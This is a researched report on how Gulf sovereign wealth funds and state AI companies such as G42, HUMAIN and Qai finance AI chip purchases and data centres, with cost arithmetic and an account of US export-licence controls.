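# How Gulf states use sovereign wealth to buy AI chips, and what this does to the distribution of computing power

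## Background: the chips, the states and the state companies

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are monarchies on the Persian Gulf that depend largely on oil and gas. Since 2023 their governments have spent state wealth on specialised chips for artificial intelligence and on domestic data centres to house them. Most of these chips are American designs, so a large purchase needs the US government's permission. None of the three governments publishes how many chips it has, and press figures often combine chips on order with chips already in use.

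### Chips, clusters and megawatts

An AI accelerator, also called an AI chip or a GPU (after the graphics processors from which most descend), is a processor built to do vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Training a language model and using it to answer questions both consist essentially of this arithmetic. "Compute" is the industry's term for the capacity to do it. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. Nvidia's H100, its flagship chip of 2022, launched at $34,000.

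Training a large AI model takes many chips working together. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical cluster of about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200-generation GPUs with a combined peak of 2 × 10²² operations a second. Training would use about 30% of that peak, so the cluster could do 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days. That is a hundred times the computation used to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI whose training run was the largest known at the time. On those figures, a single GPU would need nearly ten thousand years to train Grok 4. Forty thousand GPUs would need about three months, provided they worked as one machine.

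Linking AI chips into one system is expensive. The chips divide the work and must keep exchanging partial results, so they sit idle whenever data arrives late. Over 20 years, computing performance grew 90,000-fold but data transfer speeds only 30-fold, according to Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence*. Builders therefore pack the chips close together and spend heavily on the links between them. In 2019 leading systems rarely had more than 10,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). By March 2025 xAI's Colossus had 200,000, with an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power draw of about 300 megawatts (MW). Larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, and longer runs and better hardware for the rest, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*.

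Data centers can be far from their users. As Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* points out, a language model takes much longer to compute an answer than the network takes to send it across the globe. Cheap power can therefore matter more than being near a city, and this is much of the Gulf's case for hosting data centers.

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses this formula:

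$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures peak arithmetic but not memory or the links between chips, and leaving these out can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its findings, reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

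Data-centre plans usually come in megawatts instead, and here two quantities are easy to confuse. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment itself draws. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the data centre's total draw divided by its IT power, so a PUE of 1.5 means half as much again for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) links chips to total power as follows:

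$$\text{total power} = \text{rated power per chip} \times \text{number of chips} \times 1.82 \times \text{PUE}$$

The factor 1.82 covers the ordinary processors, switches and storage around the chips. Epoch AI took it from an Nvidia H100 server, and other designs will differ. At 1,000 watts each, 10,000 chips draw 10 MW, and the IT equipment as a whole draws 18.2 MW. With a PUE of 1.14, Epoch AI's estimate for specialised American AI data centres in 2023, the site needs about 21 MW. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander 2026) gives a Gulf average of 1.8, which would raise the site's needs to about 33 MW. That average describes a region whose data centres did mostly conventional cloud work, so new AI halls should have a lower PUE. A promise of "100 MW" can therefore mean quite different numbers of chips, depending on the chip, the cooling and whether the figure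 refers to IT power or the whole site.

### Four stages and three kinds of possession

A chip purchase goes through four stages. It is announced when a buyer, seller or government makes a deal or target public. It is licensed when the US Commerce Department grants an export licence, which permits shipping a controlled chip to a named buyer or place. The chips are delivered when they reach the buyer, and running when they have power, cooling and network connections and do useful work. Delivered chips sit in warehouses when the grid can't power them.

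There are also three ways to count a state's chips: those on its soil, those its entities own, and those its entities may use. The three counts can differ completely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of the leading AI models don't own the chips they train and run them on. An American company could also own a hall of chips in Abu Dhabi and rent it to customers in India. Those chips would count as the UAE's only by location.

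### The funds and the companies

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. In the Gulf, these funds draw mainly on oil and gas revenue. A state AI company is a company that a state or its fund backs to build and run AI infrastructure. The UAE has G42, Saudi Arabia has HUMAIN and Qatar has Qai. They work alongside the hyperscalers, the few, mostly American companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

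| Body | State | Role | Founded | Who chairs or controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | State AI company | 2018 | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, a brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler, formed and chairs it |
| Khazna | UAE | Operator of most of the country's data centres | 2012 | G42 and MGX own it |
| MGX | UAE | Investment company for AI | 2024 | Mubadala and G42 set it up; Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it |
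| Mubadala | UAE | Sovereign wealth fund | 2002 | Government of Abu Dhabi |
| Public Investment Fund (PIF) | Saudi Arabia | Sovereign wealth fund | 1971 | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia | State AI company | 2025 | Subsidiary of the PIF; the crown prince chairs it |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Qatar | Sovereign wealth fund | 2005 | State of Qatar |
| Qai | Qatar | State AI company | 2025 | The QIA launched and backs it |
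| Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) | Kuwait | Sovereign wealth fund | 1953, as the Kuwait Investment Board | State of Kuwait |

G42 fits the label "state AI company" only loosely. Alexander, a fellow at Rice University's Baker Institute, describes it as a private company that needed more capital than it could raise, and MGX as the solution, with Mubadala investing state money alongside G42. But a ruler's brother heads both G42 and MGX, so I hesitate to draw a line between company and state.

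Kuwait has sovereign wealth but no comparable state AI company, and its government had no national AI strategy until 2024. The Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) mostly invests abroad. In October 2025, for instance, it and MGX were part of the consortium that agreed to buy the American operator Aligned Data Centers. The Gulf states have no common AI programme and to some extent compete for the same chips, partners and customers.

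### Why these governments want compute

Gulf states' investment in AI is usually explained as preparation for the end of the oil age. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026), a primer from the Middle East Institute in Washington, calls AI a hedge because the income and influence that oil and gas bring are already shrinking, though both will stay in use for a long time. Data centres suit countries with spare capital and cheap energy because they turn both into a service for export. Alexander adds that data centres give the region's energy producers a new customer at home, and that AI could reduce the Gulf's reliance on low-skilled foreign labour.

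A project of this kind doesn't have to look profitable to private investors before it starts. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), gives the example of Neom, a Saudi desert city that the state and the PIF kept funding while private investment lagged. But a government that builds ahead of demand may build something nobody turns out to need. Alexander, who is optimistic about the region, concedes that rule by a few officials and royals sometimes wastes capital on unproductive projects.

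Gulf states also want chips to build Arabic language models. HUMAIN develops ALLaM, and the UAE released Falcon Arabic in 2025. But this explains only a small part of the buying. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2023 that the Technology Innovation Institute, a state laboratory in Abu Dhabi, had trained an earlier Falcon model on 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Newer models require more chips, but serving Arabic speakers hardly requires several gigawatts. Plans of that size make sense if the Gulf sells compute to the rest of the world, and Soliman describes exporting compute as the UAE's goal.

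Another motive is diplomatic weight. Soliman argues that a state which can offer its partners both cheap oil and large-scale computing becomes harder to ignore, and that AI also strengthens armed forces and intelligence services. Some in Abu Dhabi also wanted independence. In 2023 a person familiar with the government's thinking told the Financial Times, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduced, that the UAE had decided to "own and control its own computational power and talent" and to depend on neither the Chinese nor the Americans. Buying American chips under American licences fits poorly with that goal. Soliman considers it a benefit that the deals tie the Gulf to American technology, but for a government that wants independence, this is a drawback.

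### From the 2017 strategy to the purchases of 2023

The Gulf states' interest in chips predates ChatGPT. In the 2000s the UAE became a major shareholder in GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, through Mubadala. In 2017 the UAE launched its National AI Strategy 2031 and made Omar bin Sultan Al Olama the world's first minister for AI, which some people mocked as premature. G42 followed in 2018. In 2019 Abu Dhabi founded a graduate university for AI, Saudi Arabia created its Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, and Qatar adopted a national strategy. The Gulf states set up these institutions and plans before they acquired large stocks of AI chips.

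In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Saudi Arabia had bought at least 3,000 H100s through King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a public research university, and that the UAE had secured access to thousands of Nvidia chips. At the reported price of $40,000 each, 3,000 chips would cost $120 million, the figure given in MEED's *Saudi Arabia and UAE acquire Nvidia chips* (2023). KAUST had not yet received the chips, but MEED and Data Center Dynamics expected delivery by the end of the year. The UAE's arrangement is less clear, because "secured access" could mean renting as well as buying. In July, G42 had also announced a deal worth about $900 million with Cerebras, an American chip designer, for AI supercomputers built in the United States.

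The 3,000 H100s are hard to trace. KAUST had already chosen the manufacturer HPE in 2022 to build a supercomputer, Shaheen III. insideHPC's *‘Shaheen III’* (2022) listed 704 GPU nodes with four Nvidia Grace Hopper Superchips each, or 2,816 in total, and gave 2023 as the year of full operation. (Data Center Dynamics later reported 700 Grace Hoppers, apparently confusing nodes with chips.) According to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025), the finished system has 2,800 of these chips, and the university took ownership of them only in October 2025, under the conditions of a US export licence. A month later the machine ranked 18th in the world on the TOP500 list. KAUST's *Shaheen III Supercomputer* gives its measured performance as 122.8 petaflops. Researchers were due to start using it in early 2026.

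Each Grace Hopper chip contains a GPU of the H100's generation, so the "at least 3,000 H100s" may be this same machine under another description. Data Center Dynamics treated them as two separate purchases, but none of these accounts settles the matter, so adding the two together risks counting the same chips twice. Shaheen III alone took three years to go from order to transfer of ownership. The quantities were also small by later standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total above 15 million H100-equivalents, in data that The Decoder dated to January 2026, and 3,000 H100s are about 0.02% of that.

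### Timeline

- 2017: The UAE launches its National AI Strategy 2031 and appoints a minister for AI.
- 2018: Sheikh Tahnoon forms G42.
- 2019: Saudi Arabia creates its Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority; Qatar adopts an AI strategy.
- September 2022: KAUST's choice of HPE to build Shaheen III becomes public.
- July 2023: G42 announces its deal with Cerebras.
- August 2023: The Financial Times reports the Saudi and Emirati purchases of Nvidia chips.
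- October 2023: The United States extends its chip controls to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and other countries, a step that the researcher Lennart Heim recounts in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.
- 2024: Mubadala and G42 set up MGX.
- 12 May 2025: The Saudi crown prince launches HUMAIN.
- 13 May 2025: President Trump, on a visit to Riyadh, promises HUMAIN and G42 more American chips, as Fortune (2025) reported.
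- May 2025: Abu Dhabi announces a data-centre campus of 5 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt for Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI and other American partners.
- October 2025: KAUST takes ownership of Shaheen III's GPUs.
- November 2025: The US Commerce Department authorises chip exports to both countries, the subject of Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*.
- December 2025: The QIA launches Qai, which announces a $20 billion joint venture with the investor Brookfield.
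- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel go to war with Iran, which retaliates against targets that include American-operated data centres in the Gulf.
- During 2026: G42 and its partners are due to complete the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.
- 27 October 2026: Epoch AI publishes estimates, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries, the Gulf states included.

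## How sovereign wealth becomes chips

Saudi Arabia's PIF leaves GPU purchases to HUMAIN, a company it owns 51% of. HUMAIN either buys the chips itself or finds someone else to buy them. It is a useful example because it has at least one published deal for each of the main ways to pay: equity, state loans, outside investors, joint ventures with suppliers, and leases to foreign tenants.

### How HUMAIN raises money

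Equity is money that a shareholder puts into a company in return for part of it. On 1 November 2026 the PIF and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, announced that Aramco had completed its purchase of 49% of HUMAIN. Aramco is paying about SR9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026 and contributing AI, computing and digital assets, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Although the PIF and Aramco are both arms of the Saudi state, the deal took a year to close after they signed a non-binding term sheet in October 2025. Aramco also plans to use HUMAIN's services across its operations, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). That will help keep HUMAIN's chips in use, but business from a shareholder is weak evidence of demand from other customers.

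The next source of funding was a state lender, the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), which answers to the kingdom's National Development Fund. In January 2026 it agreed a non-binding framework of up to $1.2 billion for up to 250 MW of HUMAIN's data centres (HUMAIN and Infra, 2026). The first transactions, two facilities worth up to $667 million together, followed in November. That figure is a ceiling on what HUMAIN may draw, so it could borrow less.

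Asharq Al-Awsat's *«هيوماين» تحصل على تمويل بـ667 مليون دولار لتوسيع بنية الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that one of these two loans provides $293.3 million for GPUs with an IT load of about 25 MW, and the other $373.3 million for substations, transmission and grid connections that could eventually serve up to 1 GW. Infra is therefore helping to pay for grid capacity up to forty times the load of the GPUs it is helping to fund. Its chief executive said the aim was to draw in more investment than Infra itself lends. The state is building the grid infrastructure first, which is slow and expensive, in the hope that others will then add their own chips.

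HUMAIN also wants private investors. The reported $2.5 billion raise is the initial target of a planned domestic data-centre fund, not money HUMAIN already has, and the fund still needs regulatory approval, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). A separate fund would finance GPUs and other computing equipment. Separating them makes sense because a building can earn rent for decades, while a GPU loses most of its value in a few years, so some investors may want to fund only the buildings. HUMAIN has sought such partners since its launch. Semafor's *Saudi’s AI company HUMAIN plans $10B venture fund* (2025) reported that its chief executive, Tareq Amin, was seeking investment from American technology companies in May 2025.

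In a joint venture with a supplier, the chip seller also invests in the business that deploys the chips. In May 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, announced that it and HUMAIN would invest up to $10 billion in 500 MW of computing capacity over five years. HUMAIN now has a joint venture with AMD and Cisco, which makes networking equipment. In August 2026 AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN (2026) announced that their first system, built with AMD's MI355X chips, was serving customers. They plan to add up to 250 MW from 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030. The Russian-language report *AMD и Cisco запустили ИИ-инфраструктуру в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) notes that the partners did not disclose the running system's size, utilisation, customers or prices. It is therefore a rare Gulf cluster that is confirmed to be running but has no public chip count.

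If AMD invests a dollar in the venture and the venture spends it on AMD chips, AMD gets the dollar back as revenue and keeps a stake in aging hardware. That stake gives AMD a reason to care whether anyone uses the chips, but the arrangement also lets AMD record sales that outside demand might not have produced.

HUMAIN's plans depend most on foreign tenants. The company intends to sign customers before it builds, then use their contracts to borrow from banks and investors, who will lend more readily against promised rent than against a forecast. In October 2026 Nebius, an AI cloud company, signed a preliminary framework for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, the industrial part of Neom, half of the 100 MW under construction there. The capacity would become available in phases from the end of 2027. HUMAIN has also set aside 50 MW of a planned Nvidia purchase for an unnamed American client. A prepayment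 would help HUMAIN more than either arrangement because it would bring in cash before the data hall opened, but EnterpriseAM mentions none in the Nebius deal.

### The cost of one gigawatt

Alexander puts the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at $10–20 billion or more. Adding up the parts from Saudi deals and Nvidia's prices gives almost $40 billion.

Chips are the largest part. The Next Platform's *Saudi Arabia Has The Wealth*, written when HUMAIN launched, estimated that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200-generation GPUs cost $3.4 million, or about $4 million with its share of networking and storage. Eight racks draw about 1.16 MW. For a gigawatt of IT power:

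$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{MW}}{1.16\ \text{MW}} \times 8\ \text{racks} \times \$4\ \text{million} \approx \$28\ \text{billion}$$

That pays for roughly half a million GPUs but not the building to house them. HUMAIN has an SR8.8 billion contract with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi firm, for a 250 MW data centre. The calculation below assumes that this contract covers construction and cooling but no chips, and that the 250 MW refers to IT power.

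| Part of the site | Basis | Cost for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, network and storage | 72-GPU racks at $4 million each | about $28 billion |
| Building and cooling | SR8.8 billion for 250 MW | about $9.4 billion |
| Substations and grid connections | Infra's loan for links of up to 1 GW | at least $0.4 billion |
| Total | | about $38 billion |

The grid figure is a minimum because Infra may be lending only part of the cost, and it includes no power station.

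A one-gigawatt site costing $38 billion would use up everything the PIF holds in its treasury. The cost is about 4% of the fund's total assets, which exceed $900 billion, but The National's *Saudi wealth fund PIF’s profit doubles on higher revenue* (2026) reports that 76% of those assets are local investments, such as an airline, a bank and a mining company, and that only 4% are in the treasury. Four per cent of $900 billion is $36 billion.

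A one-gigawatt site would cost more than twice the PIF's 2025 net profit of $17 billion. Profit is only a rough measure of cash, since it includes gains that bring no money in. The fund invested more than $199 billion at home from 2021 to 2025, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn*. That is about $40 billion a year for everything from housing to desert cities, and one gigawatt would take nearly a full year of it.

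HUMAIN aims to reach 1.7 GW in 2027 and 3 GW by 2030. On the same arithmetic, the 2027 target would cost about $65 billion. Aramco's cash and Infra's November facilities come to $3.3 billion, or 5% of that, not counting whatever the PIF itself has put in. HUMAIN can't plausibly buy all those chips. It could more easily build the data centers and let tenants bring their own chips, which would cut its costs by about three quarters. The chips would then be in Saudi Arabia but belong to the tenants. In November 2025, for example, HUMAIN (2025) announced that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, would deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in Riyadh.

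### Why published costs differ so much

Much of the disagreement comes from what each figure covers. In 2025, Amin put the cost of HUMAIN's planned 6.6 GW at $77 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Saudi Arabia Unveils $10 Billion VC Fund*. That is $11.7 billion per gigawatt, enough for the building and a small fraction of the Nvidia chips it could hold. The low end of Alexander's range is also close to the price of a building alone. AMD's figure of up to $10 billion for 500 MW works out to up to $20 billion per gigawatt, but it describes what two partners may invest, which can differ from what the site costs.

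Loans cause the same confusion. Infra's $293 million loan for 25 MW of GPUs also happens to equal $11.7 billion per gigawatt, but at The Next Platform's prices, 25 MW of chips would cost about $700 million. The loan would cover about 40% of that, and HUMAIN would have to fund the rest.

The chip bill also depends on what "gigawatt" refers to. If it means the power for the whole site and the PUE is 1.8, the computing equipment gets only 556 MW and the chip bill falls from $28 billion to under $16 billion. The number of chips also depends on the model. HUMAIN's October order with Nvidia consists of about 6,000 B300 GPUs for 14 MW and about 21,000 newer Vera Rubin GPUs for 70 MW, which is 2.3 kilowatts per B300 and 3.3 per Vera Rubin. At those rates, a gigawatt would hold around 430,000 B300s or 300,000 Vera Rubins, at different prices.

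Some figures are probably attributed to the wrong project. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) puts the cost of the entire 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi at around $30 billion. That would be $6 billion per gigawatt, less than the cost of the building alone in the example above. The partners it lists are those of Stargate UAE alone, and $30 billion would be believable for that project's one gigawatt.

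### Who loses if the chips stand idle

If the chips in a gigawatt site stay competitive for five years, $28 billion of hardware loses $5.6 billion of value a year, or about $470 million a month, whether or not anyone uses it. The owner loses that much for each month that a delayed grid connection keeps the chips idle. An empty building loses value far more slowly, and a substation remains usable by the next tenant.

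If HUMAIN's chips earn too little, the PIF's and Aramco's shares in the company lose value before any lender loses money. Infra loses next, because it is repaid only if HUMAIN can pay. AMD and Cisco share the loss on whatever they have invested in their joint venture, though AMD will already have been paid for its chips. Private investors in the planned funds would also share the loss, which is much of the reason for inviting them.

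The order of the first two hardly matters to the Saudi state. The minister who chairs Infra and the governor of the PIF both attended the signing of the November loans. The government stands behind both the lender and the borrower, so a default would move the loss from one public balance sheet to another. Private capital and foreign leases are the only channels that take real risk off the state.

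How much risk a lease removes for the landlord depends on its terms. A tenant that must pay for ten years whether or not it uses the hall carries the risk of weak demand. The landlord takes that risk back if the tenant can leave after two years, when the chips are also two years older. If the tenant owns the chips, the landlord never carries the risk of their ageing. A preliminary framework such as the Nebius one does not settle these terms.

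Tenants can also fail. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026), a critical essay on the Gulf's ties to Silicon Valley, gives the example of Oracle, which borrowed billions to build data centres that OpenAI promised to lease. OpenAI's ability to pay depends on raising more money. HUMAIN has tied itself even more closely to a tenant, xAI. In November 2025 the two companies agreed to develop a site of more than 500 MW in Saudi Arabia, and in February 2026 HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI. If demand for AI computing slumped, HUMAIN could lose rent at the same time as its chips and xAI shares lost their value.

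### The money spent abroad

Gulf funds have invested in the American AI developers xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The QIA began backing xAI in 2024, and HUMAIN later put $3 billion into its $20 billion funding round. Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI shortly afterwards, and HUMAIN's stake became SpaceX shares. MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024, and Mubadala bought Anthropic shares that had belonged to the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. The QIA joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and MGX joined its $65 billion round in May 2026.

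Such shares give a state a claim on the company's profits and perhaps a vote. Customers buy time on the company's chips under separate contracts, and neither Hancock nor Powers describes any Gulf stake that includes it. The stakes are also small. SpaceX valued xAI at $250 billion, so $3 billion bought HUMAIN little more than 1%, although HUMAIN called itself a "significant" minority shareholder. All the investors in Anthropic's May 2026 round together bought less than 7% of a company valued at $965 billion. Anthropic said it would spend the money on expanding its own computing capacity, so in this case Gulf wealth did help buy chips, but for Anthropic's use.

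The xAI deal comes closest to an exception, though the compute goes from Saudi Arabia to xAI. The joint Saudi site is meant to train future versions of xAI's Grok models and serve their users. Saudi Arabia gets chips on its soil and a large tenant to use them. The $3 billion investment may have helped to win that tenant, but the site agreement came three months earlier, so the timing doesn't prove it.

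A small stake can give an investor a lot of influence if the investor has something the company can't get elsewhere. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, it received a board seat, and one condition was that G42 end its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology firms, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, a policy analysis. G42 needed chips and models that only American firms could supply. Anthropic can raise money from many places, so MGX or the QIA has much less influence over it.

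In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators, but he thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier of AI without the money. He continued to oppose large training clusters in the Middle East. He still worried that a company hoping for a fund's money in the next round would find it harder to refuse the fund's other requests. A fund needs no legal right to gain this kind of influence, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

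The purchase of Aligned Data Centers gives the buyers buildings rather than shares in a developer. The consortium includes MGX, the Kuwait Investment Authority, Nvidia, Microsoft, xAI and the asset manager BlackRock. It valued Aligned, which has 5 GW of capacity, at $40 billion, or $8 billion per gigawatt. That price is close to the cost of the building in the worked example, and is consistent with Aligned leasing buildings to tenants who supply their own chips. The UAE and Kuwait are investing for rental income; the purchase adds no computing power in the Gulf and doesn't give either state the use of the tenants' chips.

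### What the funds disclose

The PIF issues an annual report, carries ratings from Moody's and Fitch, and files consolidated accounts with the London Stock Exchange. The accounts show total assets of SR4.54 trillion, or about $1.2 trillion, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Public Investment Fund’s profits soar 152% to $17.33bln in 2025* (2026). This is more than the $900 billion above because consolidated accounts count everything the fund's subsidiaries own, including what they bought with borrowed money. Arab News puts the share of assets inside the kingdom at 80%, while The National, reporting the same results, puts it at 76%. None of these figures gives a separate amount for AI or chips.

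Most of the figures for the other funds come from outside tallies. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that in 2025 Mubadala invested $12.9 billion in AI and digital infrastructure, the Kuwait Investment Authority $6 billion and the QIA $4 billion, together about a third of the $66 billion that sovereign investors worldwide put into the field. But its count of sovereign capital for the year includes commitments and announced partnerships as well as completed deals, and "digital infrastructure" can include phone masts. The figures are therefore upper limits on what the funds spent on AI, and they can't be converted into a number of GPUs.

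### Does the AI industry need Gulf money?

Alexander argues that Gulf capital is important for financing AI data centres. He cites a McKinsey projection of $5.2 trillion in data-centre spending by 2030 and says that even the largest technology companies now borrow heavily to keep up. Indebted governments can't fill the gap, but the Gulf states exported $313 billion of capital in 2024, and their sovereign funds manage more than $5 trillion.

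Powers describes the same flows as support for American asset prices. He says Gulf money has propped up American finance since the 1970s, when the oil states agreed to invest their export earnings through Wall Street, and that Silicon Valley is the latest recipient. In his view, the investments brought little technology or productive capacity to the Gulf. The ruling families expected American protection in return, and the Iran war has shown how little they can rely on it. Powers gets some facts wrong (the PIF launched HUMAIN on its own, without xAI), but his main argument doesn't depend on them.

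Each seems to be right about a different set of companies. Powers puts the hyperscalers' expected capital spending for 2026 at more than $800 billion. If Mubadala, the Kuwaiti fund and the QIA repeated their 2025 investments, they would add less than 3% to that. Microsoft and Amazon would build without this money. The AI developers rely more on outside capital because they spend far more than they earn. HUMAIN alone supplied 15% of xAI's round, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly sought $50 billion or more from the Gulf's funds since early 2026. That would be about a sixth of all the capital that the Gulf states sent abroad in 2024.

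Pledges are a poor guide to actual spending. Saudi Arabia promised to invest $450 billion in the United States during Trump's first term but spent about $92 billion, according to The Next Platform. Such pledges have since become part of the bargaining over chip licences, which gives governments another reason to promise large sums.

### War, oil and the budget

The fiscal objection to the programme is that the Gulf's wealth is finite, mostly tied up and already promised elsewhere. Before the war with Iran, the International Monetary Fund expected most Gulf states to run budget surpluses for five years, including $158 billion for the UAE. The UAE's surplus would pay for about four of the gigawatt sites in the example. Alexander expects the war to change these forecasts but doesn't predict the direction for every state, because a lasting rise in oil prices could leave some of them better off.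 However, a state that can't export its oil through the Strait of Hormuz gains nothing from a high price.

So far the spending has continued. MGX invested in Anthropic three months after the war began, and Aramco completed its HUMAIN purchase in the autumn. In August 2026 a consortium led by the PIF closed a $55 billion takeover of the video-game company Electronic Arts, more than the cost of a gigawatt of AI chips and the building to house them. The PIF still has money to invest, but AI chips are only one of the things it can spend it on.

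Amin now says he wants HUMAIN to depend less on its shareholders' funding. That could be ordinary prudence or a sign that the PIF has set a limit, but public information doesn't show which. In July 2026 the PIF signed a framework worth up to $15 billion with the US Export-Import Bank, a government lender. Eligible PIF companies can use it to finance purchases of American goods and services, and the agreement covers cooperation in advanced technology. If HUMAIN qualifies, the US government could lend Saudi Arabia the money for chips whose export it must also license.

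## How US export permission sets the limit

A Gulf company that can afford AI chips still needs the US government's permission to receive them, even if the chips never enter the United States.

### Why Washington has a say

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government regulate exports, onward shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules.

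Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. BIS has jurisdiction over these chips through its foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology. The version for advanced chips applies worldwide. A controlled chip stays controlled inside a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a Gulf fund can't avoid the rules by ordering finished machines from a Taiwanese company.

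Changing supplier doesn't help much either. AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same approvals as Nvidia's (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its*, 2026). The remaining option is Chinese chips, but according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the Commerce Department told industry in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, 2025).

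### How a licence works

The company that ships the chips normally applies for the export licence. Microsoft, for example, used to need one to send chips to its own data centres in the UAE. Applications can take months and often run late, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

The exporter first checks whether the chip is powerful enough to need a licence. BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

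$$\text{TPP} = \text{peak operations per second (in trillions)} \times \text{bit length of the numbers used}$$

A data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled category at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, more than three times the threshold. Less powerful chips can also qualify if they pack a lot of performance into a small area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS added this density test in 2023 to replace a limit on the speed of the links between chips. Designers could meet the old limit by slowing the links without reducing the chip's processing speed.

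BIS next looks at where the company taking final delivery and every end user are located and headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi needs a licence because its parent is Chinese. BIS repeated this in guidance of May 2026, which Mondaq summarises using the UAE as one example.

BIS can then attach conditions. Those for the Gulf are mostly unpublished, but Patel and colleagues describe what they think adequate safeguards would include. Inspectors would visit without notice and count the servers. Operators would verify the identity of anyone renting more than a set amount of compute and watch for sudden surges in outgoing data, which can mean someone is copying a model. Patel and colleagues warn against relying on software that reports a chip's location, because someone with physical access to the chip can fake the report.

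Exporters also file their shipments in a federal database and keep records for five years. A BIS rule of November 2026 lets them send AI chips without a licence to five countries outside the Gulf if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Exporters who do so must file a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Nobody has published an equivalent record for the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

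### From the 2023 controls to the Diffusion Rule

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, targeted China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). To stop Chinese buyers from going through third countries, the new rules required licences for exports to 43 countries in three of the bureau's existing country groups. These included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which were already in group D:4 because of concerns about missile technology.

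According to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), the United States prohibited major GPU exports to the Gulf in this period because it feared the chips would end up in China. Legally, however, exports required a licence, and smaller sales could go through. KAUST received the chips for Shaheen III under such a licence.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The rule let close allies buy almost freely and effectively shut out China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It gave all other countries, including the Gulf states, a national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data-centre operators with a special authorisation could exceed the cap, but American cloud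 companies could place no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country.

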